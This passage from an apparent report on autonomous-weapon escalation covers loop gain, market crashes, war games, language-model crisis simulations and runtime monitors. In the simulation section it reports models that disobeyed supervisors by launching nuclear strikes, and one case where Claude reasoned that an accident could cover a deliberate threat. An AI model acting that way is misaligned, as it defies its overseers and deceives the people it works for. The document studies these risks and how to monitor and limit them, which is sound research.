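Suppose, as an invented illustration, that the rival state has its own flotilla and that both navies let their boats return fire without an officer's consent. The two sides' software follows the booksellers' rules, with shots instead of dollars, and a full round takes two seconds. A minute then allows 30 rounds, and the rate of fire grows by a factor of

1.2684³⁰ ≈ 1,250.

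It doubles about every six seconds. With a gain of 0.8, it would fall to about a thousandth of its starting level within a minute.

Even an exchange that dies away can do more harm than the first shots. If a side opens with ten shots and fires 0.8 times as many in each later round, it fires

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

shots in total. With a gain of 0.95, it fires 200. A navy should therefore want a gain well below 1, not just below it.

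Slower replies limit how much the rate of fire grows in a given time, even if the gain stays the same. Suppose one side requires its officer to approve each reply, which takes 40 seconds. The gain is still 1.27, but only one full round now fits in a minute, so the rate of fire grows by 27% in that minute instead of 1,250-fold. A delay on one side slows the whole loop as long as the faster side keeps waiting for replies.

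### Richardson's stability condition

In the 1930s the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with similar mathematics. If x and y are the armaments of two states, his equations are

rate of change of x = ay − mx + g

rate of change of y = bx − ny + h.

The constants a and b measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. Restraint, mainly from the cost of arming, enters through m and n, while g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead a state to arm even without a rival. The race settles down if

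mn > ab,

and otherwise it can grow without limit.

This test is equivalent to requiring a loop gain below 1. If y stays fixed, x stops changing when mx = ay + g, so each extra unit of y eventually adds a/m to x. Each extra unit of x likewise adds b/n to y. A full round therefore multiplies the original change by ab/(mn), which is below 1 exactly when mn is greater than ab.

The formula also shows how a crisis could make a stable relationship unstable even if neither state changes much. Suppose that m and n are both 1, a is 1.2 and b is 0.6. One state overreacts, but the race still settles because the gain is only 0.72. If fear makes both states react 25% more strongly, a rises to 1.5, b to 0.75 and the gain to 1.125, so the race no longer settles.

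Arms races unfold over years, so taxpayers and finance ministries have time to object. An exchange between automated systems may last only a minute, and the software has no such restraint unless its designers build it in. Richardson said his arms-race equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, so they describe two automated flotillas better than two governments.

### Testing with half of the loop missing

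The navy can measure how its own boats react, but the loop gain also depends on the rival country's software. Suppose the navy's testers find that its boats fire 1.27 shots in response to each shot from the rival. That is safe only if the rival's boats fire fewer than 0.787 shots in response to each of the navy's, and the testers do not know whether they will. Altmann and Sauer conclude that armed forces cannot test or train for such interactions beforehand.

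The rival has good reason to keep its software secret. Scharre points out that an adversary who can predict an autonomous system's behaviour can exploit it. For example, a rival that knew the boats always follow the nearest drone could lure them all to one end of the patrol box.

Watching the rival's boats in peacetime helps only a little, because the rival may reserve some settings for war. Its boats may also react only above a certain threshold. If they ignore one approaching boat but attack when three approach, a cautious trial with one boat would suggest a gain of zero, meaning no reaction. A trial with three would reveal the reaction, but it would also start the clash the navy wanted to avoid.

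Both sides also keep changing their software. If each issues an update every month, on different dates, each pair of versions is in use for about 15 days on average. Testers who need ten months for the helicopter trials would be far too slow, even with a perfect copy of the rival's current software.

Testers can still run the boats' software against many simulated opponents, some cautious and some aggressive, and record which ones produce a growing exchange. The navy could also require that its boats never answer with more than half the force they receive. This would keep the gain below 1 against any opponent that answers with less than double. Testers can verify that limit without the rival's software, but boats that reply at half strength may lose a real fight.

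Such a requirement must also cover actions short of gunfire that could provoke the other side. The boats may speed up to keep a drone in view, the rival's software may respond by switching on its fire-control radar, and the boats' software may classify that radar as a sign of attack. Testers who measured only how the boats respond to gunfire would miss this loop.

### The flash crash of May 2010

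Financial markets provide the best-documented cases of competing programs reacting to each other faster than people can follow. Staff of the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote the official account of the 2010 crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The European debt crisis had already unsettled the market that day when a trader's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Scharre notes that the program ignored price and time and completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours.

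The program also contributed to a feedback loop. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the regulators found that the program sold more as trading volume rose. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, absorbed some of the sales at first, then began passing the contracts to each other. According to figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The high volume, which would normally suggest that the market had plenty of buyers, came largely from the same contracts changing hands.

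A hypothetical rule shows how this could become a spiral. Suppose a program sells one contract for every ten traded in the previous minute. If each contract it sells then changes hands 12 times, volume rises by 12 and the program sells another 1.2 contracts. The gain is 1.2, so the selling grows. If each contract changes hands only five times, the gain is 0.5 and the extra selling dies away.

The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). CNNMoney reports that the Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value. Duffy (2010), in testimony to the Senate banking committee, said that a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second then triggered an automatic safety mechanism at the futures exchange, which paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the E-Mini rose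 by more than 40 points in three minutes. The CFTC explained that the pause gave new orders time to arrive, so that buyers could return before another wave of automatic sales.

Researchers still dispute what caused the crash. Scharre reports that in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market through high-frequency trading. A CFTC official called the trader's conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance in orders that helped bring about the crash. If so, the crash resulted partly from an attack on predictable programs. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the fall worse, and that several causes probably combined.

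### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fast system can also do great damage without a spiral. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal intended for the new code activated that old function.

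This function originally counted completed trades and stopped when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest the old function. The eighth server therefore kept trading after it had filled the orders, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 19,000 per order.

Feedback between the booksellers' programs made each action larger than the last. Knight's server had a different problem, which was that it kept acting because it lacked the feedback that should have stopped it. A boat could likewise keep firing if its software does not register that a target has sunk.

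Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual holdings build up on a monitor, but the monitor did not display the firm's limits and could not stop the trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and criticised Knight's earlier reviews, which had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

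### Where the market analogy holds and where it fails

Trading programs and automated weapons are both used by competitors who hide their systems' rules and gain from speed. An opponent who works out the rules can exploit them. A system can also pass its owner's tests and cause trouble only when it interacts with a rival's system.

The main difference between a stock market and two opposing navies is that an exchange can stop trading, because every order passes through its computers, while no one has similar power over both navies. Scharre reports that trading pauses occur on an average day, and that American exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Altmann and Sauer likewise object to relying on fail-safes between states, because no higher authority can enforce shared rules. A hotline between governments can help, but a call takes minutes, and each side must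 believe what the other says.

Markets also recover more easily than military confrontations do. When a price falls far enough, other traders can profit by buying, which slows the fall. The E-Mini rallied within minutes. No one in the strait has a similar incentive to absorb gunfire, and the loss of a ship is permanent.

In other respects, the analogy with a market crash exaggerates the military danger. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, while a boat has to move, aim and reload, which limits how closely a naval clash could resemble a crash.

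### Ammunition, distance and command

Ammunition limits how far an exchange of fire can grow. In the invented example, suppose that each flotilla carries 2,400 shells and one side opens with ten shots. With the booksellers' gain, that side will have fired everything after 18 rounds, or about 35 seconds, so the 1,250-fold growth could never happen. But the shells fired by then may be enough to sink both flotillas. The limit also does not apply to jamming or cyberattacks, which do not use up ammunition.

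Movement takes time too. Two flotillas 20 km apart, each advancing at 25 knots, would take about 13 minutes to meet, so officers could notice the approach, ask for orders and turn their boats around. But a shell can cross 1 km in about two seconds, and an electronic signal takes almost no time. The objection is therefore convincing for forces that stay far apart, but not for gunboats that already patrol side by side, as Altmann and Sauer's scenario assumes.

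Commanders also want to control their weapons, if only to protect their own forces. Scharre notes that operators kept the Patriot errors from growing into mass fratricide by quickly regaining control after each mistake. In *AI and Autonomy in War*, CNA, an American research organisation, argues that people who voice common fears about military AI often overlook how armed forces use weapons, as part of a larger process with many decisions. CNA rates the real risk behind these fears as low, but it measures risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide, so its rating provides little evidence about escalation between two states.

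Control over firing may also leave the two sides' systems free to react to each other in other ways. The flotilla's specification requires consent to fire but not to follow a drone. Suppose each side's software sends twice as many boats as it detects approaching. If the navy sends one boat, the rival sends two, the navy four, the rival eight and the navy all twelve. The two flotillas are now close together without the officers having approved a shot, and each officer has less time to judge the next alarm. The preference for control may also weaken if commanders come to believe that slower boats will lose.

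### A local clash and a general war

No flash war is on record, but this offers little reassurance because opposing automated forces have not often met at close range during a crisis. Even five such encounters without a clash would only put the rate of clashes below about 45% per encounter, by the calculation used for test flights. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that fully autonomous weapons were not yet operational, so the years before then provide almost no evidence. Drone fighting in Ukraine doesn't test the argument either, because the two sides were already at war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article published by the United States Air Force's Air University, argues that making educated guesses about such weapons carries far less risk than waiting until the technology has matured. That is a reason to study the problem early, but it isn't evidence that a flash war is likely.

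The strongest objection is that political leaders decide whether to go to war. Lin-Greenberg's historical cases show that leaders often hold back even after deaths. Software that returns fire in two seconds can start a clash, but it cannot mobilise an army or order an invasion. A general war would normally require many further decisions over hours or days, and leaders could stop at each one.

The flash war argument is therefore much stronger for a fast local clash than for a general war. The argument for a clash needs only the first five premises in the table, and engineers can study most of those with simulations and trials. Whether a clash becomes a general war depends on how leaders respond, which no test of the boats can establish. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 crisis in 20 leads to a fast clash and that leaders turn 1 clash in 50 into a war. War would then follow 1 crisis in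 1,000. Better software might halve the number of clashes, but a government that assumed every clash was deliberate could raise the risk of war again.

A clash can also make restraint harder. Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could threaten nuclear weapons or their command systems, which would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous even if neither planned such an attack. They expect less danger of this kind of escalation when only one side has autonomous weapons, because two automated forces would not be reacting to each other.

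The danger is greatest if the boats hit a crewed vessel. If 30 seconds of firing in the strait sinks a patrol ship with forty sailors aboard, the rival's leaders may face demands for retaliation before their engineers can tell them which side's software fired first.

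## What war games, simulated crises and past accidents show

Researchers have used war games with human players and simulated crises played by language models to study how a rival might respond to a mistaken shot or a local clash. Past accidents show what real officers and leaders did after a machine or crew made an error.

### RAND's game about machine speed

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), RAND researchers ran a war game set in a future East Asia. In the scenario, which Wong describes in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every country had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

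Fukuda retells the moves in a 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. American and Japanese warships held an exercise around the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, in which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank, and then shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

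RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account points at least as strongly to an AI-recommended move that the other side could not interpret, and to a series of attacks on uncrewed craft, which probably seemed low-risk because nobody died. Neither cause depends on speed, so slowing the boats down would not remove either one.

RAND also compared different combinations of who makes the decisions, people or machines, and who is exposed to fire. Escalation is least likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can intervene and losing machines creates less pressure to retaliate. It is most likely when machines decide and crews are exposed. In the game, the United States and Japan were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second, but the more cautious side lost the initiative. A navy can choose only its own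 arrangement, not its opponent's. The invented flotilla has no crews and needs an officer's consent to fire, but it faces a crewed patrol ship, so its mistakes could still kill people.

One game is weak evidence about how often escalation occurs, because a single game can escalate even if the scenario rarely does. Fukuda adds that results depend on the participants. The autonomous systems were imaginary, so findings about their speed depend partly on what the game's designers assumed. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios.

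Breaking Defense reports on another game, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, about uncrewed craft meeting Chinese ones. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for these craft even if China rejects or breaks them. Their conclusion is consistent with the fact that either side can reduce the loop gain alone. But it is only their opinion, and the game did not measure whether the protocols work.

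### Language models in charge of nations

Software can repeat a simulated crisis hundreds of times, whereas games with people take months to organise. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models of the time run simulated worlds of eight invented nations. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations, and each run covered 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and the researchers gave each action an escalation score.

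All the models escalated, and they did so in no reliable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but that most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models with similar results. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

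Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had more than 100 national-security experts play a crisis between the United States and China in which an automated weapon misfires, and ran the same crisis with simulated teams of OpenAI models. The choices of people and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players or asked directly for the team's decision. Describing the players' backgrounds to the models did not reproduce the differences between real players.

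Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-sided games, with 329 turns in total, as leaders of invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

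At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. There were no human players, so Payne could compare the models only with history and theory.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. A tester who ran only the games without a deadline would still have thought GPT-5.2 much more restrained than it was.

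In Payne's games, a nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. In two of the three cases where a model reached strategic nuclear war, an accident had escalated an already extreme choice. The side responsible did not always treat its accident as something to correct. In one case, Claude wrote in its reasoning that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Hotline designers should therefore not assume that the side at fault will use the hotline honestly.

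### Do the models or the rules cause escalation?

The rules of Payne's game may explain part of his result. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and the gain grows with the gap between the two actions. A side wins once its lead reaches five points. A player who escalates less than the opponent therefore loses territory, however the opponent interprets that restraint. In a real crisis, a concession can bring something in return, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba and the United States privately agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

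*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. The players avoided war in the first version, and again in the second, when the researchers gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

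League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a list, so either the goals or the list could explain the different results. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, covering all four combinations of free or listed moves and assigned or self-chosen goals. Other researchers blame the training text, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear deterrence than about calming a crisis. The experiment would show how much the rules matter, but testing the effect of training text would require models trained on different texts.

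In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler task and many more runs. They gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding sentences about the threat, and ran each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9%.

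That looks very different from Payne's 95%, but the two figures measure different things. Payne counted games, and an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 45%.

The number of decisions could therefore explain much of the difference. The rest could come from differences in the rules, scenarios or models, or from the way each move provokes the next. A system that seems safe when it answers single questions may still be dangerous in a long exchange.

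The answers also varied a great deal. The researchers gave the models each escalation prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. A separate study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), found that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

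The evidence that models favour aggression is mixed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to people's in the early rounds but diverged later. The models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation and included little reasoning about an adversary.

### What a simulated leader shows about a fielded weapon

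These experiments provide almost no evidence about the flotilla's recognition model, which labels objects and has no representation of a crisis, a reputation or a deadline. Nobody can use a chatbot's behaviour when playing a president to estimate how often the recognition model will mislabel a helicopter.

The experiments are more relevant to decision-support tools and AI agents. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still affect those decisions through the assessments and options they produce. An officer given three forceful options for responding to a lost drone may never consider waiting. Testers should therefore check which options a tool leaves out as well as which one it recommends.

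Testing also needs to cover the exact product that officers will use, because its instructions, goals and answer format may matter as much as the underlying model. A navy cannot treat Payne's 95% or Jensen's 23% as the failure rate of a tool with different instructions. But these studies show which conditions to vary, including deadlines, assigned goals, the country in charge, the language and the length of the exchange.

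Models are also poor substitutes for the rival's leaders. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation. They also warn that running one model a thousand times only measures its biases more precisely. Researchers need to compare the model with something outside it to find out whether those biases match human behaviour.

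### Four accidents that did not lead to war

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found within minutes that no missiles were coming.

A weapon that responded automatically to the display would have treated the exercise as a war. The officers stopped the escalation by comparing the display with the raw sensor data, which gave them an independent source of evidence. A program could have made the same check faster. Designers can keep or remove this safeguard whether the system is automated or run by people.

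On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure. He later said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Altmann and Sauer imagined a similar error starting a flash war.

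Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war. But a system that passed alarms straight to the leadership would have removed his judgement from the process. He relied on his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin, not just on the satellite data. Software could have applied the same reasoning only if its designers had anticipated this kind of error.

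People supervising a weapon system can introduce errors of their own. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. Software that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude might have prevented the shootdown.

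The Iranian leadership's response limited escalation after the shootdown. Iran called the attack deliberate but did not retaliate openly against American forces, and about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Its leaders had time to think, and eight years of war had left them with few good military options. If Iranian coastal missiles had fired automatically at any ship that attacked an aircraft, the leaders could not have chosen whether to retaliate.

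On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that landed near Mian Channu in Pakistan, killing nobody. Pakistan tracked the missile but did not fire back, even though India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later. Automatic air defences that shot the missile down would have done little harm, whereas an automatic return strike could have hit India before Pakistan knew that the missile was unarmed. Similarly, for the flotilla, software that intercepts an incoming drone carries less risk than software that attacks whoever launched it.

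Iran and Pakistan responded differently from the opponents in Payne's games, who usually answered nuclear moves with further escalation. The comparison is loose, since neither incident involved nuclear weapons, but it gives another reason not to treat the models' behaviour as a forecast of what leaders would do. But the historical record may make leaders look too reliable. Payne points out that the record of nuclear restraint could reflect survivorship bias, because the only crises available to study ended without nuclear use.

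### An escalation trial for the flotilla

A navy can study the rival's likely response before it deploys the boats. In the invented strait, the navy wants to know whether a clash is less likely under its rule that only one slow boat may come within 3 km of a crewed rival vessel. The testers compare this rule with the original software, which sent four boats at high speed. They also include crewed patrol boats that make the same approaches, so they can tell whether the opposing side is reacting to the automation or to armed boats coming close.

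An independent opposing team plays the patrol ship's captain and his superiors. Its members know the rival's doctrine and do not report to the developer. They see only what the ship's sensors would show, and nobody tells them which software the boats are using or whether a fault has occurred. They may respond however they like, because a fixed list of options could affect the result. Observers who also do not know which software is in use then rate each response on a scale the navy set in advance.

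| Level | What the opposing team does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Continues its patrol or moves away |
| 1 | Warns the boats by radio or light |
| 2 | Calls reinforcements or aims its weapons |
| 3 | Jams the boats or fires warning shots |
| 4 | Fires at the boats |
| 5 | Attacks another target, such as a port or a crewed ship |

The main measure might be the share of runs that reach level 4 within 15 minutes. If the navy chose the level after the runs, it could pick whichever one made the new rule look best. With five levels and a 5% chance of a false difference at each, the chance of at least one false difference would be about 23% if the levels were independent. The levels are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

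Before each move, both sides write down what they intend and what they think the other side intends. Payne's method of recording predictions and announced intentions separately from actions is a useful model. Suppose that in 40 runs the boats are only following a drone. The opposing team believes it is under attack in 12 runs and fires in 9 of those 12, but fires in only 1 of the other 28. Misreading is then the main problem, and a radio message or a clearer manoeuvre might help. If the team fired just as often when it understood the boats' purpose, better signals would make little difference, and the navy would have to keep the boats further away.

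To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of runs that reach level 4, the trial needs about 82 independent runs for each version of the software. If each team plays four runs and its results have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the navy needs about 39 teams for each version, and more for the crewed comparison. The programme is large, but it needs no live ammunition and can begin before the navy buys a boat. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to explore how armoured vehicles with AI might perform.

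Language models could make the trial cheaper by searching for dangerous situations. Several different models could play thousands of encounters, and the navy could give the most dangerous encounters to human teams. Only the human results should count towards the main measure.

In some runs, the testers can also introduce a fault that makes a boat fire at a rescue helicopter, and have the navy's explanation arrive after one minute, after ten minutes or not at all. This would provide evidence of how often the rival believes the shot was deliberate and how often it then hits back before an explanation arrives. The first worked example assumed figures for both. The test would also show how quickly a hotline has to work.

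Even a careful trial cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis. League and Dawson note that war games strongly encourage players to act, whereas a real captain may prefer to wait. Junior staff may also respond differently from senior officials. Lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament, list this sampling problem as an open question. If these biases affect two versions of the software similarly, the difference between their escalation rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

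Before the first run, the navy should write down which results would make it change the boats. For example, it might decide that the boats must turn back at 6 km instead of 3 km if a single slow boat still draws fire in more than 10% of runs.

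## Limits, monitoring and retesting in service

Even after thorough trials, a navy won't know how its boats will behave in every encounter or how the rival will respond. But it can limit the harm an undetected fault could cause and keep checking the boats in service.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that tracks a system in use and overrides it when it nears a forbidden state. Engineers often build one using a design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple trusted controller can do very little, but engineers can verify that it works correctly. A switching rule gives the trusted controller control before the system crosses the boundary of the states from which that controller can still prevent harm.

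The boundary has to leave room to react. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Suppose that the monitor has to keep the invented boats inside their patrol box. A boat that travels at speed v and slows at a rate a needs a distance of

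v² / (2a)

to stop. At 25 knots, or 12.9 metres per second, and with a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, that is about 165 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to add a margin, based on how far the system could move between two checks. If the monitor checks once a second, this adds 13 m. Another 20 m for errors in the boat's position brings the total to about 200 m. At 10 knots, 50 m would be enough.

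The rule also needs a condition for returning control to the complex controller. If control returned as soon as the boat was clear of the boundary, the complex controller might head straight for the edge again, and the two controllers could swap every few seconds. The trusted controller could instead keep control until the boat is 500 m inside the box.

It also needs a safe action to fall back on. An aeroplane has to keep flying, for example in a circle. A boat can stop, but that is not always enough, because a current of 2 knots would carry it 200 m in just over three minutes. The trusted controller therefore has to hold the boat's position or turn it back.

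This design is attractive mainly because the proof of safety does not depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change that controller without verifying the monitor again. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further and replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks during operation. In its case study, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

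The proof depends on knowing where the boundary lies, a limitation that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also stresses. If weed on the hull or a damaged engine doubles a boat's stopping distance, a monitor that uses the old distance will act too late.

### The system that keeps fighters off the ground

The best-known military success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. In an F-16, the complex controller is usually the pilot. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

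In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor called on him three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The U.S. Air Force reports that Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, this would support a failure rate below about 0.2%. But each flight averaged about 16 recoveries, which may not be independent of one another, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The sponsored Defense One article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) credits the system with saving ten pilots in nine F-16s. These rescues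 show that it works in service, but calculating its reliability would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent.

Much of the design work went into avoiding false alarms. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The flotilla's designers face the same problem, because officers will want to disable a monitor that often blocks justified shots.

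### Why the wrong target is harder to avoid

Auto GCAS needs a map, the aircraft's position and a prediction of its path. It does not have to identify the ground, which stays where the map shows it and is not disguised. A monitor that prevents attacks on the wrong target has to identify the target correctly, and the recognition model may have failed to do so.

A model may also change its label from "helicopter" to "drone" between two video frames without warning, whereas a diving aircraft gets closer to the ground every second. The safe response is less obvious too, because holding fire could let an armed drone reach a crewed ship, while pulling up rarely does harm. The Air Force Research Laboratory notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS, which an enemy in the strait could jam.

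A navy can still monitor part of the problem. The flotilla's specification permits fire only at aircraft with a wingspan below 3 m. A conventional program could estimate an object's size from radar and stop the gun from firing at anything larger, however the model classifies it. This would protect a rescue helicopter with a 10 m rotor, but not a fisherman's small drone. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception in this way. It favours using different algorithms or types of sensor over duplicating components.

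### When one fault defeats both controllers

Suppose that the complex controller fails once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses 1% of failures. If the two are independent, the chance of an uncorrected failure is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. But if a tenth of the controller's failures also blind the monitor, for example because both rely on a camera facing the sun, the chance is

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109,

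or about 1 in 9,000. The shared weakness makes the combination eleven times worse. Improving the monitor so that it missed only 0.1% of the other failures would barely help, since the result would still be about 1 in 9,900. Halving the share of failures that blind the monitor would bring it to about 1 in 17,000. The navy should therefore spend its money on a separate sensor before it refines the monitor's software.

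The two controllers can also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the trusted controller or the switching rule, the protection is lost. A separate processor with its own power supply would remove this weakness.

Measuring the monitor's miss rate is difficult because failures are rare. Testers would have to see the monitor catch about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, and a controller that fails once in 1,000 uses would need some 300,000 uses to produce that many. Testers can produce failures faster by feeding wrong labels to the boat, but if they do so on a clear day, they will not discover that low sun blinds both the model and the monitor.

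### Limits on area, time and shots

Fixed limits reduce the harm from a fault even if nobody has predicted its cause. The Department of Defense directive requires limits on time and area but sets no maximum number of shots or rate of fire.

A shot limit would protect against a fault like Knight Capital's, in which a server kept trading because it received no signal that it had filled the orders. Suppose a boat's software fails to register that a target has sunk, and its gun keeps firing every two seconds. If the officer takes 40 seconds to notice and stop the gun, it fires 20 shots. A separate counter that allows three shots for each consent would stop the gun after three.

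Limiting the rate of fire slows an exchange between two flotillas, but it also weakens their defence. Suppose ten drones attack together and each takes four shots to stop. The boats must fire 40 shots in the 50 seconds the drones take to close from 3 km to 500 m, which is a rate of 48 a minute. A limit of 20 a minute for the whole flotilla would allow only about 17 shots, enough to stop four drones. An enemy who knew the limit could also use decoys to draw some of those shots. A low limit therefore makes more sense in a tense peace than in open war.

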